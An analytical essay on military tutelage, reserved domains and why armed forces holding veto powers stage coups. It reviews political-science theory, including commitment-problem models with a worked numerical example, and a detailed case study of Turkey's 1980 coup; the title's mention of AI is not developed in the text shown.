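# When armed forces with veto powers turn to a coup: threats to reserved domains, and what they imply for withdrawing authority from AI

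## Reserved domains, tutelary powers and the threat that sustains them

Civilian control of the military is the principle that lawful civilian leaders, rather than officers, decide what the armed forces do. Many countries have only partly followed it. Elected civilians form the cabinet, pass laws and manage the economy, while the armed forces control a few matters themselves, such as their budget or internal security, or claim a right to step in when a government goes beyond what they will accept. Political scientists call this tutelage. Turkey, Pakistan, Thailand and Myanmar have all had versions of it, and in all four the military at some point overthrew the civilian government and took power.

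Under the usual, strict standard of civilian control, civilians in principle have authority over every military decision, even how to punish a sentry who falls asleep on duty, and officers have only the authority that civilians delegate to them (Kohn 1997). Every government delegates a great deal, for convenience or out of tradition, and a general who chooses his own tactics is not a sign of tutelage. The problem arises when civilians want to take back some of that authority and cannot.

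### Tutelary powers and reserved domains

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Democratic Consolidation in Post-Transitional Settings* (Valenzuela, 1990), written as one dictatorship after another gave way to an elected government. Valenzuela asked when a country that had made this change could count as a settled democracy. Winning an election was not enough, because the guarantees that persuade generals to leave office are often ones that an elected government must later undo to gain full authority.

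Some of those guarantees amount to a *tutelary power*, a broad, ill-defined power of unelected people to oversee an elected government. Courts and audit offices also oversee governments, but only for specific purposes, such as checking compliance with the law or looking for corruption. A tutelary power may be held by a formal body, like the officer-dominated Council of the Revolution in Portugal after 1974, or rest on a constitutional phrase that makes the armed forces guarantors of the institutional order, as in Chile's 1980 constitution. Sometimes it has no written basis and rests only on the officers' habit of describing themselves as the permanent institution of the state and governments as transient ones.

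A *reserved domain* is narrower than a tutelary power. It removes a specific area of policy or authority from the control of elected officials. Examples include the defence budget, officer promotions and the curriculum of the military academies.

Put like that, the definition seems to catch too much. The United States keeps interest rates out of the hands of elected politicians by giving them to the Federal Reserve, and few people would call that tutelage. Valenzuela adds two conditions. Elected officials must want to control the area, and what stops them must be a veiled or open threat of a return to authoritarian rule. Ordinary democratic insulation comes out of negotiation among people who represent some recognised part of the public. A reserved domain is an imposition by people who answer to no voters but have enough of a grip on the state to make a threat credible. The test therefore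 concerns how the insulation came about and what keeps it there, and an organisation chart will not settle it. His own list of reserved domains in Chile includes an autonomous central bank, because the outgoing dictatorship created it and named its first board. (Some of the board members were sympathetic to the democratic opposition, which muddies the example a little.)

The test is hard to apply from outside. An elected government may never try to change the army's budget, and Valenzuela concedes that it is not clear whether such inaction comes from conviction or from impotence. He finds it implausible that a government would be content with the arrangement, and thinks it would be dangerous even then, because an army that runs its own affairs has the organisation and the weapons to start questioning other policies. A reserved domain is therefore easiest to identify when civilians try to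 take control of it.

### The threat underneath

Valenzuela identifies four "perverse" elements that keep a democracy from consolidating: tutelary powers, reserved domains, electoral rules that outgoing rulers designed to under-represent part of the electorate, and a widespread belief that a coup or an insurrection remains a possible way of changing the government. He singles out this belief because, he argues, the other three could not survive in the long run without the threat of overthrow. They frustrate election winners, who tolerate them for fear of losing democracy altogether. Legal wording has a limited effect, since people can ignore a constitutional clause once they no longer fear the consequences.

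The threat also reinforces itself, in a process Valenzuela calls *perverse institutionalization*. When officers, or civilians with friends among the officers, hint at a coup and the government gives way, they use the hint again, and everyone else begins to plan around it. Strikers, farmers who block the capital with tractors and investors who pull out their money all know that enough disorder might bring in the army. Opposition politicians cultivate officers to have a threat of their own. To keep the officers from listening to the opposition, the government courts them too and grants what they ask, which leaves the army more autonomous and more political. Each concession may well prevent a coup that year, but it also confirms that the army is worth appeasing.

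Where nobody believes a coup is possible, unions have to consider how a strike will affect their party's chances with middle-class voters, and a general who protests to the government risks only his career. This is why Valenzuela reads a dispute over military pay or human rights trials as being about both the issue itself and the precedent it sets for who can force whom. After Spain's coup attempt of February 1981, which King Juan Carlos helped to defeat, a coup was no longer an option there. Raúl Alfonsín's government in Argentina also defeated several military revolts in the 1980s, but a coup remained an option in that country.

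This argument rests on cases, mostly from Latin America and southern Europe, rather than on any measurement of how often one successful threat leads to another. It also doesn't imply that tutelage soon collapses. Elected governments can succeed one another for a long time because their leaders take care never to challenge the officers. Valenzuela accepts that this is stability but does not count it as progress towards democracy.

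### Why elections do not reveal it

Bünte (2021), in *Ruling but not Governing*, used Myanmar to argue for a separate category of political regime, the *tutelary regime*, in which elections may be real but unelected guardians constrain whoever wins them. Most classifications rank regimes by how competitive their elections are. By that measure Myanmar looked fairly democratic after 2015, when voters threw out the party the army favoured and the army let the winners take office. But the constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for officers and let the commander-in-chief choose the security ministers. Identifying a tutelary regime therefore requires looking at civil liberties and the guardians' interference as well as the voting. The guardians can also be clergy, as in Iran.

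Bünte describes three roles that such a force can play at once. It is a ruler in the fields where it makes and carries out policy itself, as Myanmar's army did in defence and internal security. It is a partner in government where civilians need its cooperation, for instance because officers sit in the cabinet. It is a veto player where it can block elected civilians' decisions. Myanmar's officers could block constitutional amendments, which needed more than three quarters of the votes in parliament.

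Researchers who count coups overlook military tutelage just as easily as those who look at elections, because a country can go decades without a coup when its officers can constrain elected leaders by other means. Croissant, Kuehn and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the fallacy of coup-ism*, criticized much of the research on armies and new democracies for focusing on coups and ignoring the many other ways officers limit what elected leaders can decide or carry out.

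### From a private warning to a coup

In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), which *On Horseback for How Much Longer?* (2014) describes as a classic, the British political scientist S. E. Finer ranked those other ways by severity. The lowest level is influence, followed by blackmail, the displacement of one civilian government by another, and finally the army supplanting civilian rule altogether.

A more detailed sequence is useful for following particular crises. The first step is a private warning, in which a commander tells a minister that the officers are unhappy. The next is a memorandum, in which the officers put their demands in writing and deliver or publish them without stating the penalty for refusal. A force with formal powers can instead use a legal veto, through its seats in parliament, a security council or friendly judges, without having to break any law. In a forced resignation,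 officers make a minister or a whole cabinet leave while the other constitutional institutions keep working. The last step is the seizure of office. Officers do not have to take these steps in order, and every step short of a coup is one of their *lesser instruments*.

The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* uses "coup" loosely, extending it to "judicial coups" and to coups that protest movements set off. Powell and Thyne (2011) compared fourteen earlier studies in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* and chose a tighter definition. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. It need not involve bloodshed, and it succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet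 hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed. Powell and Thyne still used this wording in August 2026, when their list gained a provisional entry for an attempt in Niger.

Each part of Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes some events. Military pressure forced out the cabinet of Argentina's President Frondizi in 1959, but they do not count it because Frondizi stayed. They also exclude the South Vietnamese officers who dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders in December 1964, because those officers did not move against the president. In 2008 a Thai general bluntly advised the prime minister to step down, which was legal and so counts as pressure, not a coup. They leave out plots and rumours because nothing overt has happened and because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. They also leave out Turkey's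 "postmodern coup" of 1997, as Powell confirmed in an interview for WorldViews' *Map*.

Forced resignations are the hardest cases to distinguish from coups. A prime minister who resigns on a general's advice loses office about as completely as one who leaves under guard, and it can be hard to establish afterwards whether anyone broke the law. But a definition of a coup that covered every such case would also cover the military's lesser means of pressure, and we could not then ask why officers sometimes abandon those means and seize power.

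### The puzzle, and three answers

An army with its own budget, autonomy and a veto already has most of what armies usually want from politics, while civilian politicians take the blame for problems such as inflation. Steven Cook's study of Egypt, Algeria and Turkey, discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Militaries in the Middle East*, found that officers there wanted to rule but not to govern. A democratic façade shielded them from the daily problems of running a country.

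*Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014), a review of research on dictatorships since the Second World War, reports that regimes run by a group of officers survive less long than democracies or other kinds of autocracy. Their leaders also lose office more often than other autocrats, mostly to fellow officers. Holding power splits an officer corps into factions, and officers often care more about the unity of the army than about staying in government, so they negotiate their return to the barracks. Only about 43% of military regimes between 1946 and 2010 fell to insurgency, uprising or invasion, compared with more than 90% of one-man dictatorships. A general who makes himself sole ruler can cling to power more stubbornly, but he has more reason to fear prison, exile or assassination afterwards. Seizing power therefore endangers the army's cohesion and possibly the life of the man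 at the top. Why a force with vetoes would take those risks depends partly on what sort of arrangement tutelage is, and the literature supports at least three views.

Tutelage may be stable, and the Carnegie Endowment (2020) offers an economic explanation. Civilian rulers can enlarge the economy by cooperating with business, while officers can only use coercion, so there is more to share when civilians govern and treat the army well enough that it does not rebel. This works if the officers trust the civilians to keep paying. On this account, Algeria, Egypt, Jordan, Sudan and Syria used outside revenue to fund large armies generously and often avoided coups. But Egypt's army overthrew an elected president in 2013, and Sudan's officers removed the country's ruler in 2019 and their civilian partners in 2021.

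Alternatively, tutelage may be a stage on the way to a coup. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) models rulers who depend on the army to defeat mass opposition. The army uses that dependence to demand autonomy and a say in policy, and it threatens to intervene if the rulers break the compromise. Both the model and Svolik's data show that intervention is most likely when the mass threat is moderate. The civilian rulers in the model are dictators, so it applies only loosely to elected governments. *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, an LSE student project covering 150 countries over four decades, found that military influence in government was the strongest predictor of coup risk, more than six times as important as the next variable. This is a correlation, though, and some armies may have influence because their countries were already prone to coups.

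Tutelage may instead be one phase of a cycle in which officers take power, find that governing divides them and leave in exchange for guarantees. The guarantees become reserved domains, elected civilians challenge them, and the officers return. Global-e's *The Coup Trap* is named for the finding that states with past coups are much more likely to have others, and the LSE project associates a coup in the past five years with about 10 percentage points of extra risk. In May 2014, Thailand's army seized power for the twelfth time, after a decade that Crisis Group's *A Coup Ordained?* (2014) describes as an intensifying cycle of election, protest and government downfall. Some countries do escape the cycle. According to Cambridge University Press' *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (2026), civilian-led coalitions in Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay negotiated their way out, while rulers in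 Mexico and Nicaragua purged the security forces and built durable dictatorships.

These views differ most over what to expect when civilians try to take control of a reserved domain. If tutelage is a stable arrangement, the officers would usually respond with a memorandum or a court ruling and go no further. If it is only a stage, a coup would be the normal result. On the cyclical view, a coup is also expected, but the officers eventually hand back government and keep their prerogatives, so the next elected cabinet faces the same problem.

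## Why a force that already holds vetoes would seize power

An army that can block a law this year may not be able to block one in five years. By then elected civilians may have appointed new commanders, won another election and taken over ministries that officers used to run. The government can promise to leave the army's position alone, but it would have to keep that promise after the army has lost the power to punish anyone for breaking it. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise once the balance of power has shifted.

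The idea is familiar from research on war. Robert Powell (not the Powell who counts coups) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to fighting. If a state is strong now but knows it will soon be weak, its rival can keep the peace only by promising it, year after year, at least as much as it could secure by force today. Once the rival is strong enough, it will want to break that promise. The declining state foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage. An army that expects to lose power to an elected government has the same motive for a coup.

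### Soldiers who expect to lose their jobs

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, turned this reasoning into a model of a new democracy with three groups: a rich elite, a poorer majority of citizens, and soldiers, who come from that majority. The elite rules at first and may build an army to hold off democracy. If this repression fails, the citizens gain the legal right to govern, but they cannot disband the old regime's army for one period.

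Within that period the government moves first, announcing taxes, public services and a wage for soldiers. The army's commander sees the offer and decides whether to attempt a coup. If he does not, the soldiers collect their wage, and in the next period the government disbands the army and they become ordinary workers. If he does, they forfeit the wage. The coup succeeds with probability γ. If it succeeds, the soldiers raise as much tax as the economy will yield and keep all of it forever. If it fails, they become ordinary workers. Compared with staying loyal, a soldier therefore loses only one period's wage when a coup fails.

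Let β be the discount factor (how much a payment next period is worth today), *m* a soldier's wage under a military dictatorship and *a* a worker's income in a settled democracy. Soldiers stay loyal only if today's wage *w* satisfies

w ≥ [β / (1 − β)] × γ × (m − a)

The right-hand side is what soldiers expect to gain from a coup over all future periods, and the government has to match it in a single payment. With β at 0.9, the fraction in brackets is 9. The formula leaves out promises of good wages later because no soldier would believe them. In the basic model, the army's only function is to repress citizens, so an elected government will always disband it at the first opportunity.

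There is also a limit to what the government can pay now. A dictatorship of soldiers already extracts the most revenue it can and spends it all on them, so *m* is the highest wage that any government could afford. Putting *m* in place of *w* gives the highest chance of success at which the government can still prevent a coup:

γ = [(1 − β) / β] × [m / (m − a)]

If β is 0.9 and soldiers under a dictatorship would earn twice a worker's income, the limit is about 0.22. Below that limit, the citizens always prefer to pay and no coup takes place, while above it the army always attempts one. A believable promise of decent wages would leave both sides better off, because a coup attempt destroys part of the country's output. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that informal understandings, in which each side's conduct depends on how the other has behaved so far, do not make the bargain work.

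The result is therefore that soldiers cannot be bought with promises, though they can be bought with cash in hand if their coup would probably fail.

One extension of the model comes closer to tutelage, where reform is possible but has no fixed date. A foreign threat makes the army necessary, and the government can reform it only once the threat ends, which has the same chance of happening each period. The smaller that chance, the easier it is to prevent a coup. In the numerical case above, the limit rises from 0.22 when reform is certain next period to 0.42 when it has a one-in-ten chance. An army may therefore be less dangerous when the country needs it, because it can then expect to keep its position.

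Some of the model's assumptions make coups look more attractive than they are. Military dictatorships in the model never end, whereas Geddes and colleagues found that regimes run by groups of officers tend to be short-lived. Plotters who fail in the model also go back to work, although real ones may be imprisoned or executed.

### Vetoes on paper and control on the ground

In *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar*, Fearon and Francois (2026) ask why generals would ever let civilians govern. In their model, an army in power constantly risks revolution, and a handover would leave more for both sides to share. But once civilians are in office, they make the army an offer each period, and the army accepts it or attempts a coup. Civilians have no reason to offer more than a coup would be worth to the officers, and leaving office lowers that value because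 seizing power from outside is harder than keeping it. The officers foresee this and never leave office, even if the difference is slight.

Generals often give up power under a constitution they wrote. Fearon and Francois cite a count by Albertus and Menaldo in which 39 of 80 transitions to democracy since 1945 took this form. They doubt that the vetoes in such constitutions protect the officers enough. A new government can declare the constitution illegitimate, or work around it in steps that are each too small to justify a coup. The officers are safer with direct control of people and money, such as a ministry whose staff answer to them, or mines whose profits never pass through the treasury. Parliament can pass a law about the mines, but it has to risk a fight to take them.

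This partly answers a question Chadefaux (2011) asks about wars in *Bargaining over power*: why does a rising state not calm its rival by limiting its own future power? States sometimes do this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. Leaving the army in charge of the mines is a domestic equivalent.

Such an arrangement can last while the army's capacity for a coup declines, and it may end in full democracy without a coup. It becomes dangerous when the army learns in advance that it will lose that capacity. Fearon and Francois model this with a signal, such as an election result, that sometimes reveals the loss to both sides one period ahead. In the model, an army that sees the signal always attempts a coup, because it will get nothing after the loss and any chance of success is better than that. They interpret Myanmar's 2021 coup this way.

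### Buying the army off with influence

Civilians might try to satisfy officers with a larger role in government. *Soldiers or Bureaucrats* (Leon 2009) models a politician who assigns the army in each period either to defence or to other policy, such as building roads or running banks. A general who cares enough about policy will attempt a coup if the politician keeps him on defence. Giving him a policy role prevents the coup, but the country then loses any war it has to fight. If the politician considers the risk of defeat worse than the risk of a coup, she keeps the army on defence. On this view, civilians grant vetoes and policy roles to avoid coups, and coups happen when civilians are unwilling to grant them.

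Leon's argument is weak here because he assumes that an army with a policy role has no capacity for a coup, while the armies in question have both policy powers and the means to seize power. His statistical test doesn't show that a policy role keeps an armed force from staging a coup, because it examines only how coups relate to war. In data from 1965 to 1999, he found that coups against civilian governments were least common where war was either very rare or very frequent, as his model predicts.

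### The guardianship dilemma

Any force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the *guardianship dilemma*, and they usually conclude that a government in greater danger needs a stronger army and so runs a greater risk of a coup. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this overlooks what happens to the plotters after the coup. In their model, a ruler chooses a general and gives him resources, and the general decides whether to attempt a coup. Whoever is then in charge has to defeat a threat from outside the government, such as a foreign army or a rebellion. The general gains nothing by seizing power if he then loses it to that threat, so a serious threat keeps him loyal.

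If the ruler and the general both know how serious the threat is, no coup takes place. The ruler gives the general just enough to keep him loyal, even if this leaves the country badly defended. Coups become possible when only the general knows how serious the threat is. A ruler who expects a large threat pays for a large army, and if the threat turns out to be small, the general has the means for a coup and little to fear from the threat after he takes power.

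McMahon and Slantchev also object to the commitment argument. No government can disband an army overnight, they argue, so the continuing threat of a coup should be reason enough to keep paying soldiers well. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, in which the army disappears after one period. It is weaker against the gradual erosion that Fearon and Francois describe, where each small step slightly weakens the army's threat and so the government's reason to pay. McMahon and Slantchev's own result is also hard to apply to tutelage, because their ruler prevents coups by choosing the general and setting his budget, powers that an army with reserved domains has often taken from civilians.

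### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose that tutelage is worth 10 a period to the officers and life after reform is worth 4. The discount factor is 0.9, which makes a permanent income of 4 worth 40 today. In each period there is a chance *r* that the government will carry out its reform, after which the officers can neither recover their position nor stage a coup. If V is the value of staying put, then

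V = 10 + 0.9 × [40r + (1 − r)V]

which gives V = (10 + 36r) / (0.1 + 0.9r).

A coup has a 0.7 chance of success. It is worth 110 to the officers if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected value is 77. The officers have little to gain from power itself, because 110 is the value of receiving 11 a period and they already receive 10.

| Chance of reform each period (r) | Value of staying put | Chance of success above which a coup pays | Payment per period that would prevent the coup |
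|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.91 | 7.7 |
| 0.05 | 81 | 0.74 | 9.4 |
| 0.10 | 72 | 0.65 | 11.0 |
| 0.20 | 61 | 0.56 | 14.4 |
| 1.00 | 46 | 0.42 | 41.0 |

With no prospect of reform, a coup would not be worthwhile for the officers. It becomes worthwhile once r, the chance of reform each period, passes about 0.07, or one in fourteen. At r = 0.2 it is well worth attempting, and it stops being worthwhile only if its chance of success falls below about 0.56. The last column, which keeps that chance at 0.7, shows why raising the officers' pay cannot always prevent a coup. If the treasury can pay them no more than the 11 a period that they could take for themselves, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, higher pay prevents the coup only while r is below about 0.1.

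The exact threshold matters little because it depends on the assumptions. If a coup only restored the old arrangement permanently, and so was worth 100 instead of 110, the threshold would be about 0.11. If failure left the plotters with the same 4 per period that they would get under reform, it would fall to about 0.025. But in each version, officers who would gain little or nothing by ruling still have a reason to seize power.

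If a memorandum or a friendly court ruling can cut r, the chance of reform, from 0.2 to 0.05, staying put becomes worth 81, which is better than a coup. The example therefore suggests that officers would use these milder measures when they expect them to keep the chance of reform low enough, and would seize power only when they doubt it.

### What the cases should show

If this account is right, expected reform should matter more than past reform. Suppose the government cuts the officers' income from 10 to 9 and everyone knows it will go no further. Staying put is then worth 90, and there is no coup. Officers who have lost nothing but face a one-in-five chance of reform each period value their position at only 61. Armies should therefore react to bills that have not yet passed and to elections that strengthen reformers, and may tolerate large losses if they expect no more. A coup long after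 the last reform, when no other was expected, would count against the theory.

Coups should also cluster shortly before a known deadline, such as a commander's retirement or the date for disbanding a unit, rather than at the start of the quarrel. If the officers know that nothing can happen to them this period, collecting their 10 and striking in the next period is worth about 79 today, against 77 for striking now. If they know that reform will arrive at the end of this period, waiting is worth 46 and a coup is still worth 77. But if they expect their chance of success to drop below about 0.68 by the next period, they do better to strike at once.

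The order of a government's actions should also matter. If it first reduces the coup's chance of success to 0.5, it can then pursue reform at r = 0.2 reasonably safely, but if it announces the reform first, the officers have a reason to act while their chance is still 0.7.

The safe order is difficult to follow in practice, because officers can see their chances of a successful coup falling. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used data from many countries and sixteen case studies to examine *counterbalancing*, in which rulers use other security forces as a check on the army. She found that it makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist them, but it does not seem to discourage attempts. According to The Strategy Bridge's review of her later book, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, creating a new counterweight raises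 the risk of an attempt in the following year. In an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin attributes this to resentment among soldiers. Officers acting before the new force reduces their chances would produce the same pattern, and the statistics do not distinguish between these explanations. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how failed coups affect counterbalancing by dictators, on the premise that its success depends on timing.

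### Rival explanations

A simple mistake by the officers could also explain the coup, without any commitment problem. Misperception is a serious rival explanation because the threshold in the example is so low. Officers who put r at 0.1 when it is really 0.02 will exchange a position worth about 91 for a gamble worth 77. Civilians can misjudge too, as the ruler does in McMahon and Slantchev's model, and push a reform in the belief that the army will tolerate it. If misperception was the cause, a government that could show the officers its actual plans would have prevented the coup. Better information may not help with a commitment problem, because the officers may accept that the government is sincere today and still expect it, or its successor, to act differently once they are weak.

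Personal ambition is harder to separate from the interests of the army. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the commander as a stand-in for all soldiers, but a general who must retire next month faces near-certain loss even when his army faces none. Fearon and Francois acknowledge that one Myanmar specialist mentions the commander's wish to become head of state, though that specialist also thinks the coup must have had wide support among the top generals. If ambition is the main cause, we would expect a threat to one man's post to trigger the coup, his colleagues to be reluctant or surprised, and the commander to end up with more power than he needs to protect the army.

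Officers may instead be motivated by ideology, believing that they are defending secularism, the monarchy or national unity against a party that would destroy it. If so, we would expect them to move against a party they distrust even if it leaves their budget and promotions alone, and to accept deep reforms from one they trust. The evidence for material motives is less decisive than it looks. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the political scientist Eric Nordlinger's view that most coups are "partly, primarily, or entirely" about the military's corporate interests, which leaves plenty of room for other causes.

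*Moderation of an Ideological Party* (Pokladniková and Yildiz, 2007) models a party with strong views that wins an election, chooses a policy and then faces the voters again. If it wins a second time, the state may overturn the result. The more likely this is, the less the party can expect to gain from winning again, and the less reason it has to moderate its policy before the vote. Armies that intervene to keep extremists out may therefore encourage the behaviour they object to.

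Disorder could also lead the army to seize power when nothing threatens its privileges. Street violence or a deadlocked parliament may make a coup easier and more welcome. In the example, a coup is worth attempting even at r = 0 once its chance of success exceeds 0.91. The political scientist Michael Desch, whose work McMahon and Slantchev discuss, argued that civilians have least control over the military when a state faces domestic challenges and most when it faces grave foreign ones. If disorder explains coups, they should follow the worst of the violence or deadlock, whether or not civilians are trying to curb the army.

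However, disorder sometimes depends on what the officers do. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) points out that armies can betray a ruler without a coup, by declining to put down an uprising. A force that lets disorder spread can improve its own chances of taking power, so it matters whether the officers tried to stop the violence before they cited it as their reason for acting.

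## Turkey 1980: a coup amid political violence and deadlock

The coup of 12 September 1980 in Turkey is a difficult case for the idea that officers seize power to protect what they already control. Political violence was killing more than 200 people a month, and parliament had failed for almost six months to elect a president, so disorder alone might explain the coup. If the officers were defending a reserved domain, we should be able to identify that domain and who was threatening it.

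### What the officers held after 1960 and 1971

In May 1960 a group of mostly junior and middle-ranking officers overthrew the Democrat Party, which had won three elections and then turned on the opposition and the press. According to *Praetorian Army in Action* (Esen 2020), they acted outside the chain of command and soon fell out over how long to stay in power. The moderates expelled fourteen radicals from the junta and held elections in 1961.

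The constitution of that year gave the armed forces several lasting positions. It created a National Security Council, where commanders and ministers discussed affairs of state, and made the general staff answerable to the prime minister instead of the defence ministry. Members of the junta became senators for life. The officers acquired a pension fund, which grew into a large business group. A 1935 law already made the armed forces responsible for protecting the republic, which amounts to a tutelary power. Retired officers held the presidency from 1960 to 1989, which Ülgül and Demir's history of Turkish attempts to prevent coups treats as a further control on civilian politics.

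Esen thinks the Security Council's designers wanted it partly to calm junior officers, who might plot less if they knew their generals were being consulted, and that scholars who describe it purely as an instrument of tutelage miss this purpose. The fear of plots was reasonable, since Colonel Talat Aydemir attempted coups in 1962 and 1963.

By early 1971, amid strikes and student violence, radical officers were planning a left-wing takeover. The chief of the general staff did not want direct military rule, but he did not want to lose control to the radicals either. On 12 March he and the three force commanders issued a memorandum over the radio calling for a reformist government and the resignation of the prime minister, Süleyman Demirel. Demirel resigned the same day, and the generals then purged the radical officers. Parliament stayed open, but the generals chose Demirel's successor, and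 the governments of the next two years cut back the liberties in the 1961 constitution. Esen counts this as a coup, but this report classes it as a forced resignation. It shows how much the generals could get without taking office. For the rest of the decade, in Esen's account, the high command was disciplined, kept its distance from the parties and defended its own interests against successive governments.

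### From the warning letter to the coup

In September 1979 General Kenan Evren, the chief of the general staff, asked his deputy to lead a study of whether the time had come for a coup or whether a warning would work better. *12 Eylül'e Doğru Ordu ve Demokrasi*, by the political scientist Tanel Demirel, reports this from Evren's memoirs. The prime minister was then Bülent Ecevit of the centre-left Republican People's Party. Ecevit resigned after losing by-elections in October, and Süleyman Demirel, the prime minister of 1971, returned to office in November with a minority government that depended on the votes of an Islamist party and a far-right one.

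Uçar (2026), in *12 Eylül 1980 Askerî Darbesi Öncesinin Son Demokratik Hükûmeti Dönemi Ordu-Hükûmet İlişkileri*, follows relations between this government and the army month by month. On 13 December Evren asked his senior commanders what should happen. A few wanted to take over at once, because people were dying every day, but most thought it was too early. They also discussed repeating 1971, with the army informally supervising a government above the parties, but rejected this because of their experience with the governments of 1971 to 1973. In the end they agreed to send a letter.

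Evren took the letter to President Fahri Korutürk on 27 December, and Korutürk handed it to the two main party leaders on 2 January 1980. In it, the commanders urged the parties and constitutional bodies to act together against the violence and to stop obstructing security laws, but did not say what would happen if they refused. No politician accepted that the letter was meant for him. The prime minister pointed out that his government was only 32 days old, and Ecevit replied that he had offered talks and been ignored. When the commanders signed the letter, Evren had told them that it would change nothing, but that they should send it so that no one could reproach them later.

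The commanders brought a six-page list of demands to a meeting with the prime minister on 7 January. They wanted more powers for the martial-law commanders, a maximum of thirty days in custody instead of fifteen, and restrictions on speeches broadcast by the state. He told them he could not do all of this under a democratic system. A law in February met some of the demands, but parliament could not agree on others, including special state security courts.

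Korutürk's term ended in April. Parliament voted 115 times before the coup without electing a successor. Evren wrote on 24 April that he and the force commanders would wait another week, and that if the parties did not change, the only way out would be to intervene. He considered sending a second warning letter but decided against it because he thought the opposition would use it to bring down the government. On 24 May the senior commanders decided on a coup. They first planned it for 11 July but postponed it after the government survived a challenge in parliament. In late August they chose 5 September, then moved the date to 12 September because the new martial-law commander in Ankara needed time to prepare. The 12th was a Friday, so banks and offices would be closed for the weekend anyway, and a NATO exercise would explain unusual troop movements.

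An army rushing to meet a deadline would not have put off its coup for two months, so the officers seem to have chosen the day for convenience.

### Had civilians tried to curb the army?

After the warning letter, one deputy from the governing party urged the prime minister to dismiss every commander who had signed it. The prime minister later said he had considered retiring them. But removing the chief of staff required President Korutürk's signature, and he did not trust Korutürk to give it or the other parties to support him. The letter had also come through the chain of command, so there was no isolated group of plotters to remove. The prime minister decided to play for time and help the officers where he could.

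The prime minister's government then kept two commanders in office instead of curbing them. It extended the terms of the army commander, Nurettin Ersin, who was due to retire in March 1980, and the air force commander, Tahsin Şahinkaya. Uçar reports that it would have kept the navy commander too if it had found a legal basis. The extensions meant that Ersin and Şahinkaya did not have to act before a retirement date, and both then sat on the five-member junta that replaced the government. Uçar judges that the prime minister's timidity encouraged the commanders, which is what we would expect from Valenzuela's account of concessions.

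The same prime minister had been bolder in 1969, when he made the chief of staff, Cemal Tural, retire for interfering in politics. No coup followed at the time. The memorandum came two years later, and Esen attributes it to disorder and the generals' fear of radical junior officers, not to Tural's removal.

Internal security is more plausible as a threatened domain. Martial law covered about a third of the provinces, and the government and the military blamed each other for its failure. In June 1980 the prime minister met General Necdet Üruğ, who commanded martial law in Istanbul. Üruğ said that his forces were at the limit of their strength. The prime minister answered that nothing in the law prevented them from catching murderers and that they should use the powers they had. Uçar, drawing on the political scientist Ümit Cizre, adds that the prime minister was planning to end martial law,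 which would have taken powers away from the officers, but mentions no date or bill. The officers' complaint at every meeting, however, was that civilians were too slow to give them more power, and Cizre regards the dispute over powers as a symptom of bad relations rather than their cause.

The officers could also have lost the presidency. Retired officers had held it for two decades, and dismissing the chief of staff required the president's consent, so a hostile civilian president could have made the high command much less secure. This may have been a motive for the coup, but what Evren wrote at the time shows little sign of it. He complained that parliament had not elected a president, and Cizre argues that the coup preparations followed their own timetable, regardless of the presidential vote.

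An early election could have created another commitment problem. A government with a proper majority might well have retired the commanders who had threatened it, whatever it had promised them beforehand. The prime minister said afterwards that he had been buying time until such an election, and Evren suspected as much after their meeting in January. If the commanders feared being retired, they should have wanted to prevent an election. Yet when Tanel Demirel interviewed Evren in 1998 and asked what could have stopped the coup once the decision was made, Evren said that parliament could have called an early election. His answer is weak evidence, because by then he had every reason to present himself as a reluctant plotter, but it is the only direct statement on the point, and it goes against the theory.

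### Did the army let the violence grow?

According to the general staff's own figures, political violence killed 234 people a month in the year before the coup and 24 a month in the year after it. In a 1990 book, Süleyman Demirel accused the commanders of building a stairway for their careers out of other people's blood. He wrote that more than twenty months of martial law had not stopped the killing, yet the bloodshed of 11 September stopped on the 13th. In his view, the generals changed only a few details of the law after the coup, so they could have stopped the killing before it.

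Several things support him. Evren wrote in his memoirs that intervening before the knife had reached the bone would do more harm than good. The journalist Cüneyt Arcayürek, whom Uçar cites, thought the generals were waiting for the politicians to discredit themselves completely, so that nobody at home or abroad could object. When Evren heard in January that the prime minister might resign over the letter, he hurried to assure him that it was not aimed at the government, because he feared people would say the army had created a crisis and then exploited it.

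Tanel Demirel examined the charge in detail and rejected the strong version of it. The killing did not stop overnight. The toll in the first months was higher than the monthly average of 24, and the general staff had an incentive to make the contrast look sharp. The army's failure before September was also partly due to problems it had not caused. About 17,000 of the country's 47,662 police officers belonged to a left-wing association and some 2,000 to a right-wing rival. The justice minister reported that judges in one eastern province were releasing suspects because crowds of 500 to 1,000 people gathered outside the court.

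Fear of prosecution also made the commanders cautious. Officers remembered General Mustafa Muğlalı, whom a court had convicted over the 1943 shooting of 33 villagers, and worried that they too could be convicted under a later government. This fear disappeared with the coup. The junta extended martial law to the whole country, raised the limit on detention to 30 days and then to 90, and gave its own decrees the force of constitutional amendments. By one count that Tanel Demirel cites, the security forces detained 650,000 people before civilian government returned, and official figures recorded 171 deaths from torture or ill-treatment in custody. The removal of all legal restraint on the army was a bigger change than any increase in its effort.

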